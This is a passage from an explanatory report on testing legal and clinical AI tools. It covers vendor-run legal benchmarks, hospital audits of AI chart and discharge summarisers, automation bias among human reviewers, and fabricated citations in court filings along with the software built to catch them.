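Afane and colleagues did not correct the commercial products' scores in the same way, because Westlaw AI had 596 such cases and its long answers took too much time to check. The 92% therefore shouldn't be compared with the 58% and 64%. A partial check on three types of question gives some idea of how a full correction would change the scores. On those questions, STARA found seven provisions that were missing from the key, of which Westlaw AI had found five and Lexis+ AI three. A corrected key gives a product credit for each missing provision it found, but also changes its "no"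 on the others from right to wrong. If the same proportions held for all 135, Westlaw AI would gain between three and four percentage points and Lexis+ AI would lose about one, so the gap would nearly close. Seven provisions are too few for a firm estimate, but they show that the ranking of the two products is uncertain.

The products also received different questions because their input limits differ. Lexis+ AI accepts up to 5,000 characters, enough for the full question and its accompanying definitions. Westlaw AI accepts only 300, about two sentences, so the researchers had to cut the background heavily and could not test some complex questions at all. This puts Westlaw AI at a disadvantage in a scientific comparison, though a lawyer using the product would face the same limit.

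STARA had advantages that a commercial product doesn't have. Its developers wrote search filters for the types of question in the test and let it run for days. Its result is good evidence that software can do this task much better than the two products did, given enough time and preparation. It is weaker evidence that a law firm could get 92% on questions in another area, such as tenancy law. The test covers only one area of law, so the commercial results are also weaker evidence about performance in other areas.

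### Tests that vendors agree to join

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models and products, invited vendors to take part in its tests. Its first report on legal products, published in February 2025, compared them with human lawyers on seven tasks, including summarizing documents, answering questions about them and marking up contracts. The results cover four products: CoCounsel, Harvey Assistant, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver. Harvey scored 94.8% on questions about documents. The lawyers did better than the products at marking up contracts, scoring 79.7% against Harvey's 65%, and at research in company filings. Vals AI left legal research in the usual sense for a later study.

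That study appeared in October 2025 and used 200 questions on US law. Vals AI tested three legal products from smaller companies (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search. A baseline group of lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. Overall, the four AI tools scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT did about as well as the legal products, at around 80%. The legal products scored higher on the quality of their cited sources, averaging 76% against ChatGPT's 70%.

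With 200 questions, a score near 76% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the study can't rank the four tools. It does weaken the assumption that a specialist product gives fewer wrong answers than a good general one with web access. The earlier comparison with GPT-4 could not address that question. The lawyers scored 69%, so research without an AI tool also produces mistakes. Their score depends on who they were and how long they had, and a specialist working in a familiar field would probably score higher.

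Neither Westlaw nor Lexis+ AI took part in the October study. LexisNexis joined the February study but withdrew before publication. Vendors in the February study could choose which tasks to enter, and Harvey entered six of the seven.

If vendors can withdraw from a study, its scores may be accurate for the products that remain but mislead readers about the market. Suppose ten products have accuracies spread evenly from 50% to 95%, with an average of 72.5%. If the five weakest withdraw, the published average rises to 85%. A firm that reads "legal AI now scores 85%" and buys one of the missing products would get an accuracy of 70% or less. Letting vendors choose their tasks has a similar effect, because each vendor's average then covers only the work it expected to do well.

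A withdrawal is weak evidence against a product, since the vendor may have replaced the tested version or disagreed with the marking. Readers can't tell whether a vendor withdrew for one of these reasons or because its product scored poorly. The study would be more informative if vendors had to commit before seeing their results and the tester named any that withdrew afterwards. Vendors that know when a test will take place can also prepare for it. Magesh and colleagues avoided that problem with LexisNexis by using the product as it was sold.

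### Recent results for models

Most of the newest tests of legal AI evaluate models rather than the products that lawyers buy. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, updated on October 28, 2026, tested 25 models on 262 questions written by immigration experts. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, included 75.4% of the points that the experts wanted in an answer, but it included every point on only 26.3% of the questions.

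Those two figures differ in the same way as errors per fact and errors per document, and other legal tests show the same difference. In June 2026 the best model on a benchmark written by Harvey satisfied about 83% of the individual criteria, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). The share of tasks on which the leading system satisfied all the criteria was much lower, though it rose quickly, from about 7% in May to 25% in October. On Legal Research Bench, another test run by Vals AI, that share rose from 48% in July to 55% in October.

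Harvey's benchmark also shows how a vendor can share its expertise without grading its own work. Harvey wrote the tasks, and Vals AI runs models on a set of them that Harvey has not made public. The results still don't show how Harvey's product compares with a rival's.

A test of a model can understate what a product built on it can do. Chen, Yin and Zhou built *LegalCiteBench* (2026) from 1,000 US court opinions and asked 21 models, without search, to name the cases a court had cited. The best score was below 7 out of 100. When models failed, nearly all of them still named specific cases instead of giving no answer. That is a good reason not to ask a model without search for citations, but a legal research assistant looks them up. The scoring is also strict, because a real and relevant case counts as wrong if the court didn't cite it.

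A test of the model alone can also miss faults that the product adds. The database may be incomplete or out of date, the search may return the wrong cases, and the vendor may limit the length of questions, as Westlaw did. Models depend most on search for recent law. Vals AI found that models met on average only 7.3% of the experts' points on immigration rules from 2025 and 2026, compared with 64% for established law. Web search helped, but even the best model with search met only 43.1% of the points on recent rules. A product with a well-maintained legal database might do far better, but its vendor would need to test it on recent rules to show this.

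In November 2026, Scale AI and IMDA, a Singapore government agency, released a benchmark of 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law and used it to test 19 models (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*). The benchmark measures whether a model notices when a question lacks a necessary fact and asks for it. IMDA also helps run a programme in which outside companies test finished products. One company tested LawNet AI, a research assistant built by the Singapore Academy of Law, for wrong and incomplete answers, leaks of its internal instructions, and consistency when users rephrased a question or made typing errors.

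*Grounding Legal Research*, a summary by the testing company Resaro, reports that small changes in the framing of a legal question can change the correct answer, so a question without enough context has no single right answer to mark against. This applies to any test of this kind. A buyer can learn from the summary that an independent company examined the right product for the right faults, but it gives no error rates, so the buyer can't tell how well the product did.

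### Access and licence terms

Independent testers need access to the product, and the vendor's terms limit how they can use it. LexisNexis's 2023 terms, which Magesh and colleagues cite, prohibit access by a program. A person may still type in questions, but a large test is laborious because someone has to paste in hundreds of queries and copy out the answers. The fifty-state test avoided this problem because a single survey returns an answer for every state, so 40 types of question produced more than a thousand answers.

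Magesh and colleagues found that access to start-ups such as Harvey was even more restricted than access to Lexis and Westlaw. Large law firms can get access as customers. Paul Weiss, a New York firm with more than $2 billion in annual revenue, evaluated Harvey internally but published no figures, so a small firm considering the same product would have to do its own evaluation or go without one.

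Software licences sometimes forbid customers to publish test results. Such a term is often called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s showed Oracle's database performing badly. Oracle then added the ban to its licence. The Stanford teams published results for Lexis and Westlaw products by name, so their licence terms evidently did not stop them. Those terms may differ from those in a law firm's negotiated contract, and vendors can change them. Before testing, a firm should check whether its contract allows automated queries and whether it may show the results to other customers.

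## Audits of AI tools in hospital use

In August 2026 Bodanki, Capone and colleagues released an evaluation of Epic IP Insights, a chart summariser built into the software of Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health records. They collected 706 summaries from 445 hospital stays across a seven-hospital health system. An automated detector flagged as hallucinations 11.79% of the statements it checked, and the tool used on average only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

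The detector splits each summary into short statements and judges each one separately. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries, compared its judgements with physicians' on five more, and then ran it on the other 671. Those contained 40,452 statements, about 60 per summary, of which the detector flagged about seven on average. If the flags are correct and fairly evenly spread, almost every summary contained at least one hallucination.

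### How far the flagged rate may be from the true rate

In the five summaries, the detector's labels matched the physicians' for 286 of 295 statements (96.95%). Yesil Science doesn't report how many of the nine disagreements were false alarms and how many were missed errors, and the correction described earlier for an imperfect grader depends on that split. Assuming the five summaries were typical, the true hallucination rate would be about 8.7% if all nine were false alarms and about 14.8% if all nine were missed errors.

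Five summaries are too few to establish even that range. One muddled record can cause a detector to make several mistakes, so the mistakes probably cluster in certain summaries. With the modest clustering assumed in an earlier example (ρ = 0.05), the 295 statements provide about as much information as 75 independent ones. In a sample that small, an observed disagreement rate of 3% is compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 10%, which would put the true hallucination rate anywhere from about 2% to 22%. Physicians could have narrowed this range by checking six statements from each of 50 summaries. Those 300 statements would be equivalent to about 240 independent ones, though the physicians would have had to open ten times as many records.

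The agreement figure also means little without the number of errors in the five summaries. If only 3% of their statements were wrong, a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 97%.

It is also unclear what the detector counted as a hallucination. Yesil Science writes that nearly one in eight facts was "fabricated", but gives no definition. Detectors of this kind usually flag a statement when they can't find support for it in the text they search. A flagged statement may be invented or contradict the record, but it may also be a fair inference, such as diabetes from a metformin prescription, or a correct laboratory result stored somewhere the detector didn't look. Running the same detector on physicians' summaries for the same patients would help separate these possibilities. If it flagged 10% of the physicians' statements too, false alarms or a strict definition would be a likely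 explanation.

The published account includes no grading of harm, so the seven flagged statements in an average summary could be trivial or dangerous.

### Unread notes and changing summaries

Yesil Science accuses the tool of "cherry-picking" because it left more than 94% of the notes unused. That accusation is too harsh without a count of what the summaries missed. Hospital records are repetitive, partly because clinicians copy text from earlier notes, and the tool may not be meant to cover everything. Epic's product page *AI for Clinicians* describes Inpatient Insights, apparently the same tool, as analyzing "recent patient data" and highlighting important updates.

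*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic summariser at UC San Diego that was designed to summarise only certain kinds of physician notes. It used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, including its own output. Newer models can handle far more text, so a hospital can reasonably ask a vendor why its product still processes so little and how notes are selected. If an allergy appears only in a note the product doesn't process, a more accurate model still won't include it in the summary.

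The summaries also changed when the tool regenerated them. Of 385 regenerated pairs, 32.7% were identical in wording and 37.9% in meaning, so when the wording changed, the meaning nearly always changed too. One altered statement is presumably enough to make two summaries differ in meaning, so pairs that differed may still agree on most statements. If each of 60 statements independently had a 1.6% chance of changing, only 38% of pairs would match throughout. Some changes may also have been correct, if new notes had arrived in the meantime. But two clinicians caring for the same patient may still read different facts, and an auditor who approves one version has not checked the other.

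In the researchers' survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Similar shares used it frequently (46.1%) or expected it to make them more efficient (45.3%). Yesil Science reads the 45.9% figure as a sign of skepticism. It could equally be a warning, since nearly half of the respondents were willing to rely on summaries with about seven flagged statements each.

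### The blinded comparison at UCSF

Studies in which physicians did the grading have been more favorable. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), researchers at the University of California, San Francisco compared AI and physician accounts of the same 100 hospital stays, chosen at random from those that lasted three to six days between 2019 and 2022. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, all the notes from each stay except those about the discharge, and had it write the narrative part of the discharge summary.

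Twenty-two physicians reviewed the narratives without knowing which ones the AI had written. Fourteen of them, all specialists in hospital medicine, also looked for errors. Two of these specialists separately compared each narrative with the full notes. They scored each error, and each narrative as a whole, for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7, where 1 means possible distress or inconvenience and 4 means possible permanent harm.

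| Average | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per narrative | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Inaccuracies per narrative | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions per narrative | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| All errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Harm score of an error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Harm score of a whole narrative | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The AI's narratives had significantly more inaccuracies and omissions than the physicians' narratives, although the difference in hallucinations could be due to chance. The AI's errors were no more harmful on average, but there were more of them, and the reviewers gave its narratives more than twice the overall harm score. A vendor could therefore quote the score per error to claim that its product is as safe as a doctor, while a critic could dispute that claim using the score per narrative. Both whole-narrative scores were below 1, and the reviewers liked the two sets of narratives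 about equally.

Low averages can hide a few serious errors. Six errors in the AI narratives (five omissions and one inaccuracy) scored 4 or more, as did five errors in the physicians' narratives, all omissions. An audit that counted only hallucinations would have found no significant difference between the AI and the physicians, and would have missed all 11 errors.

The comparison has biases in both directions. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true, because a doctor writing at discharge can know things that nobody has yet put in the notes, and counting these as errors would make the physicians look worse than they were. But the physicians' narratives were finished documents and the AI's were unedited drafts, which probably made the AI look worse than it would after normal review. The study also excluded patients who died or moved between specialties. It left out stays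 with notes too long for the earlier GPT-4 model to read, because the researchers chose the stays before they had access to GPT-4 Turbo. Its results may not hold for the complicated patients who most need a good summary.

### Stanford's discharge drafts

The UCSF narratives described stays that had ended years earlier, so no clinician depended on them. Stanford tested a similar tool, MedAgentBrief, on current patients. The medical information service epocrates reports that the tool ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and worked in three steps: drafting, refining and checking for hallucinations. It linked each statement to its source note. From August 1 to October 11, 2025, it wrote nightly drafts from admission and progress notes and emailed them to the physicians on one general medicine unit, which was staffed by 11 attending physicians. The physicians could use, edit or ignore the drafts.

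The study's main measure was the harm an unedited draft could cause, as judged by the physicians who received it. The physicians used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%) and gave feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25 of these, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm, one was likely to cause moderate harm and none had the potential to cause severe harm.

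Stanford University (2026) announced that the study had shown the summaries "were safe". Hughes, a health technology journalist, quotes the researchers' more cautious conclusion that such tools "may be deployed safely" with appropriate guardrails.

Caution is justified because the physicians chose which summaries to rate. They gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't use, and they may have ignored some drafts because they were bad. Suppose the 12 summaries that physicians did not rate as harmless all had some potential for harm, and consisted of 7 of the 88 rated summaries they used and 5 of the 12 rated summaries they didn't use. Weighting each group by its share of all discharges would then raise the rate of potential harm from 12% to about 22%. Even in a random sample of 100, finding no potential for severe harm would leave open a true rate of up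 to 3%.

The physicians knew their patients, which helped them notice when a draft repeated a mistake from the notes. But a busy physician deciding whether to use a draft probably checks fewer statements than a reviewer whose task is to find errors. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), an earlier paper on the same tool, warns that overall ratings of summaries are subjective and that reviewers often disagree about them.

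The physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4. The study had no comparison group, so something other than the tool may have caused the fall.

### Stanford's record chat

Stanford also built ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's whole record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes its first months of use. The hospital opened it to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians on September 9, 2025, and about 1,075 completed the training and became routine users. The researchers examined 10% of conversations through December 1, a sample that included 719 summaries.

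The summaries contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each, and half contained no more than one error of either kind. Shah and colleagues define a hallucination as a statement that the source text doesn't contain or support, and an inaccuracy as one that contradicts it. For example, a summary that gives a laboratory value as 5.0 when the record gives 3.5 contains an inaccuracy. An audit that called both kinds of error hallucinations would have reported 2.33 hallucinations per summary instead of 0.73.

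An automated grader adapted from VeriFact produced these counts, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge passages of 500 characters instead of single claims or sentences. A separate prompt asked a model to sort the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies, and to rate the worst harm the unedited summary could cause, from no harm to death. The paper includes the harm scale but not the ratings.

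Under the grader's strict instructions, a fact that follows from the record only with outside medical knowledge counts as unsupported, so inferring diabetes from metformin would fail. A true statement can also fail if the search misses the passage that supports it. When the researchers reviewed errors from the pilot by hand, most involved the wrong order of events, confused numbers, an action credited to the wrong person, or a mistaken overall plan of care. But they don't report how often clinicians agreed with the grader. The figure of 2.33 errors per summary, like the 11.79% for Epic's tool, therefore counts flagged errors, and the true number could be higher or lower.

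User ratings add little to an audit. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive. Ratings also varied by task, with users approving of 73% of the rated answers that summarized a patient's history and 96% of those that identified barriers to discharge. Feedback may become scarcer as a tool becomes familiar. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that grew from a pilot with 28 physicians to 1,028 users. The volume of feedback fell after the pilot, even though use had grown. A hospital that counts complaints could mistake such a drop for an improvement in accuracy.

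### Why the results differ

The table compares the four audits. The 7.1 figure for Epic's tool is the flagged rate multiplied by the average number of statements per summary.

| | Epic, seven hospitals | UCSF | Stanford discharge drafts | Stanford record chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the tool | Vendor | Researchers | Stanford | Stanford |
| What the audit covered | 671 summaries | 100 random stays of 3–6 days | 100 summaries that physicians chose to rate | 719 summaries from a 10% sample of chats |
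| Who graded | Automated detector | Two blinded physicians per narrative | Physicians who received the drafts | Automated grader |
| Hallucinations | 7.1 flagged per summary | 0.23 per narrative | In 2% of summaries | 0.73 flagged per summary |
| Inaccuracies | Possibly included above | 0.93 per narrative | In 20% of summaries | 1.60 flagged per summary |
| Omissions | Not reported | 1.75 per narrative | In 25% of summaries | Not reported |
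| Potential harm | Not reported | 0.84 out of 7 per narrative | 1% moderate, none severe | Not reported |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies count different units. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits at UCSF. The 11.79% figure is a share of statements, not summaries. A rate of 42% of summaries could mean an average of as few as 0.42 hallucinations per summary, compared with about seven flagged statements per summary for Epic's tool.

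The definition of a hallucination affects the comparison almost as much. Epic's tool had about ten times as many flagged hallucinations per summary as ChatEHR. But if Epic's figure includes statements that contradict the record, it should be compared with ChatEHR's 2.33 errors of both kinds, which shrinks the gap to about threefold. If the true rate for Epic's tool is near the bottom of its plausible range, at 2% of statements, its summaries contain about 1.2 such errors each, close to the UCSF narratives' average of 1.16 hallucinations and inaccuracies combined. The seven-hospital audit gives a hospital good reason to investigate Epic's tool, but it doesn't establish that the tool is less accurate than the others.

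The choice of grader probably also explains part of the difference. An automated grader examines every statement, so it may find errors that a tired or hurried physician would miss, but it also raises false alarms that a physician would dismiss. Separating these effects from real differences between the tools would require giving the same summaries to both kinds of grader, which none of the four audits did. Only the UCSF audit also graded human work, and without such a baseline it is hard to judge whether two or three errors per summary is unusual.

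All four audits examined AI output before anyone had corrected it, and none measured the errors left in signed notes. Fewer errors may reach the record from discharge drafts, because a physician normally edits the text before signing it. The NYU Langone pilot in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* counted such edits, but that count differs from both the number of errors in the draft and the number left in the signed note. Epic's summaries and ChatEHR's answers may never be edited, since clinicians can read them on screen and act on them without signing anything. The same number of errors could therefore do more harm in those tools than in a discharge draft.

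Hospitals that build their own tools also have more control over them. Stanford could choose which notes MedAgentBrief read and add a step to check for hallucinations, while an Epic customer may have to accept the company's choices. But the Stanford teams were evaluating their own work. Shah and colleagues argue that hospitals should build such systems themselves and estimate that theirs saved $6 million in its first year, so they have an interest in a good result, much as a vendor does. Bodanki and colleagues tested another organization's product, so they had less reason to be lenient, although they built the detector.

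### What audits and benchmarks can each show

An audit can reveal faults that appear only when a product works with real records. A benchmark that gives the model a fixed set of notes could not have shown that Epic's tool would use only 5.8% of what was available.

Audits also show what people use a tool for. Shah and colleagues grouped the questions put to ChatEHR into 849 tasks. Only ten of the 20 most common tasks matched one in MedHELM, the framework of medical benchmarks they had used to help choose their models, so good scores on those benchmarks were no evidence of how well the tool did the other ten. Performance can also vary greatly between tasks that sound alike. In Stanford's early pilots, two-thirds of the AI summaries written for one ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with only an eighth of those written for nurses at the end of a shift.

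Benchmarks are better than audits for comparing versions because each version is tested on the same cases, while the case mix can change between audits. ChatEHR's errors fell from 2.49 per summary in a July 2025 pilot to 2.33 after the wider launch, but the tool had grown from about 150 users to more than 1,000, and the larger group may have asked different questions.

A benchmark can also deliberately include rare and dangerous cases, such as a patient with two conflicting allergy entries, that might not appear in an audit of a few hundred summaries. If experts list in advance the facts each summary must contain, the benchmark can measure omissions, which neither automated audit reported. A hospital can run a benchmark before it buys a product, as Ontario tried to do with two recordings, whereas an audit starts after clinicians have begun to use the product.

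Stanford combines the two methods for seven automated tasks, such as identifying patients who may be suitable for hospice care. For each new task, staff build a test from real patient records and clinician-approved answers, and they rerun it whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the underlying model. They also extract some of the same records again at intervals to check whether changes elsewhere in the hospital's systems have altered what the model receives. Where clinicians can mark answers as wrong during their ordinary work, staff add the marked cases to the test.

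## Whether human review catches the remaining errors

The hospital audits counted errors in uncorrected drafts. Vendors and governments often respond to such counts by saying that a professional checks every output. After Ontario's Auditor General criticized how the province had approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, the responsible minister said medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to the Canadian broadcaster CJME. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, called the scribes' inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as human review and careful procurement are in place. Thomson Reuters describes fabricated citations in court filings as "easily avoidable" if lawyers verify their material first. All three replies depend on reviewers finding most of the errors, which researchers can test.

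### How many errors get past the reviewer

The number that matters to a patient or client is the product of two others:

errors reaching the record = errors produced × share missed by the reviewer

If a hospital switches to an AI scribe that makes half as many errors, but its clinicians then miss twice the share of them, just as many errors reach the record. Suppose the old scribe makes ten errors per hundred notes and clinicians miss 10% of them, while the new one makes five and clinicians miss 20%. Either way, one error per hundred notes reaches the record. The hospital probably wouldn't notice the higher miss rate, since its clinicians would still catch four errors out of five. By the calculation used earlier to compare two versions, it would need to plant about 200 errors per version to reliably detect a rise from 10% to 20%.

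Clinicians may check a better tool less carefully and so let more errors into the record. This risk is greater where review already works well. If a tool's errors are halved but clinicians go from missing 10% of them to missing 30%, more errors reach the record. If clinicians already miss 60%, halving the tool's errors would reduce the number reaching the record by at least a sixth, even if they stopped checking altogether.

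### Automation bias

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. A user may follow wrong advice or, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains, fail to act because the system gave no prompt. Australia's health care safety commission warned in 2025 that clinicians using AI scribes are "susceptible to automation bias" (quoted in Bala, 2026, *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*).

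The clearest estimate of the effect in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
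|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below baseline. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. The review also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. If that holds for lawyers, they will accept a misgrounded citation more readily than a fabricated one.

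Both experiments tested advice about a diagnosis. Doctors reviewing an AI scribe's note were present at the consultation and can check the note against what they remember, so they may miss a much smaller share of errors.

### Errors left after physicians edit

The NYU Langone pilot in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* examined notes after editing. For 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, the researchers compared the account of the stay written by the patient's own clinicians with one generated by a tool in Epic's software. Ten resident doctors edited both versions without knowing which was which. To imitate a busy ward, they had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit each version. Eight attending physicians, who are senior to residents, then compared the edited versions, with two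 rating each pair.

The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. But the attending physicians judged the physicians' version freer of false statements in 26% of the ratings and the AI version freer in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the two ratings of each pair always matched, leaving only 100 independent comparisons. Most of the differences were slight, and the attending physicians found the AI versions more complete.

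The researchers, who included Epic staff, suggest that the lighter editing shows the AI drafts were better, but the attending physicians rated those drafts lower on accuracy. A fluent draft may get fewer edits because it needs fewer, or because its errors are harder to notice.

The pilot can't show how much of the difference came from the residents' review, because nobody counted the errors in the drafts before editing. If the edited AI versions contained twice as many errors as the physicians' versions, the AI drafts may have had twice as many to begin with, or both may have had the same number and the residents may have missed twice the share in the AI text. The three-minute limit may also have made the residents miss more errors. The tool, which is now dated, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to summarize summaries, and the results often had events in the wrong order.

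NYU Langone has since linked every fact in an AI summary to the note it came from and plans a randomized trial, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Such links make statements in the summary quicker to check but don't reveal omissions.

A smaller test had a better result. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 AI drafts and found one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, but the least experienced left it in. With only six physicians, the true miss rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to 64%, and a different fabrication might have been harder to spot. The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote their notes by hand, they left out the same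 items 21 times out of 36, so the researchers think most of the missing details were minor.

The best evidence for review comes from speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's errors usually read smoothly, so reviewers may catch fewer of them. Review also takes time. In a simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, which would add up to an hour and a half for 20 consultations.

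Hospitals can easily measure how much clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, but that doesn't measure how many errors they miss. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot in which physicians signed 14.9% of 960 notes without edits. They may have read those notes and found them correct, or not read them at all. Heavy editing is also ambiguous. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described rewriting drafts to suit the conventions of their specialty as well as correcting errors.

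### Fabricated citations in court filings

When a court finds a fabricated citation in a filing, the person who signed it either missed the error or never checked for it. Researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions about such material. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 American decisions, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

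These counts don't show what share of errors lawyers miss, because nobody knows how many they caught before filing. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares an earlier total of about 955 American cases with some 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. This comparison makes the problem look smaller than it is, because most of those cases probably involved no AI and some fabrications must have gone unnoticed. In a study cited by Williams, a detector flagged AI-written text in about 18% of a sample of federal complaints from 2026. If that share applied to all 40 million cases, the documented rate would be about one in 7,500 cases with AI-written text.

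Written policies and specialist products do not always prevent these failures. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in which a lawyer filed hallucinations even though the firm's policy required independent verification of AI output. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in *United States v. Farris*, also from 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

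A fair argument for human review is that it is easy to check whether a case exists. Even Williams, who doubts that review is enough, accepts that citation checking is a defined task with adequate tools. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) quotes a Canadian court as writing that it takes only "a simple search on CanLII", the country's free legal database. Most fabricated cases therefore probably reach a court because nobody looked them up. The check is harder for Americans without a subscription, because free US databases are incomplete and commercial providers can charge up to $100 a query.

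Reviewers also have more to check. Liu and colleagues at Princeton, who identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, gave 92 drafting requests to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT. The newer versions cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. The share of citations that were hallucinated, meaning the case didn't exist or had a different name, fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

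### Software that checks citations

Software could do some of this checking, and Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts to test how well. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written text was unlikely, and planted errors in half of them. The altered excerpts cited cases that did not exist, gave real cases the wrong name or page number, misquoted them, or misrepresented their holdings. The remaining 300 excerpts were statements by language models about what a case had decided.

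The researchers tested several models on 390 of the excerpts. GPT-5, working with legal and web search, had a recall of 84.4%, which is the share of real errors it flagged (its sensitivity). Its precision, the share of its flags that were real errors, was 40.8%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 55.0%

Anthropic's Opus 4.8, running in the company's coding agent Claude Code, had a better F1 score but missed more than twice as many errors. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

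| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Errors found, per 100 | 84 | 63 |
| Errors missed, per 100 | 16 | 37 |
| False alarms, per 100 errors | 122 | 20 |

About six in ten of GPT-5's flags were false alarms, and the proportion would be higher in most real briefs, which contain fewer errors. About a quarter of the benchmark's citations contain an error. If the tested excerpts had the same proportion, GPT-5 raised roughly 40 false alarms for every 100 correct citations. In a brief with 100 citations, three of them wrong, it would flag about 41 passages, of which only two or three would be real errors. Claude Code would flag about eight, including about two real errors. A lawyer might prefer GPT-5 for a final check before filing, when missing an error would be worse than having to look up 40 passages.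 A court clerk screening many briefs might not have time for so many false alarms.

Some false alarms came from gaps in the free case database the software searched. The database had no entry for 132 of the correct citations, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter of these as errors. Google's weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds, repeating the mistake that made real Ukrainian statutes look fabricated. A few other alarms may have been correct, because the software also found more than ten typing errors by the original human authors.

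GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because official page numbers are often available only in commercial databases. Its recall on misrepresented holdings was higher, at 83.2%, but many of those errors came from the 300 model-written statements. Since 258 of those statements were wrong, a checker could have caught every error among them by flagging all 300. GPT-5 also reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, even though they were short, and the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

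The benchmark did not measure how many errors lawyers would catch, with or without the software. Automation bias could also affect this kind of checking if a lawyer reads a passage less carefully because the software did not flag it.

### Review duties without evidence

Williams argues that legal rules require lawyers to judge how much checking a tool needs without giving them the evidence to do so. The American Bar Association's 2024 Formal Opinion 512 advises lawyers to understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to match their checking to the tool and the task. Under the opinion, they may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". New York's Part 161, in effect since June 1, 2026, includes a model rule, which judges may adopt, requiring anyone who files an AI-assisted document to "carefully review" it and "independently ensure"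 that it contains no fabricated material.

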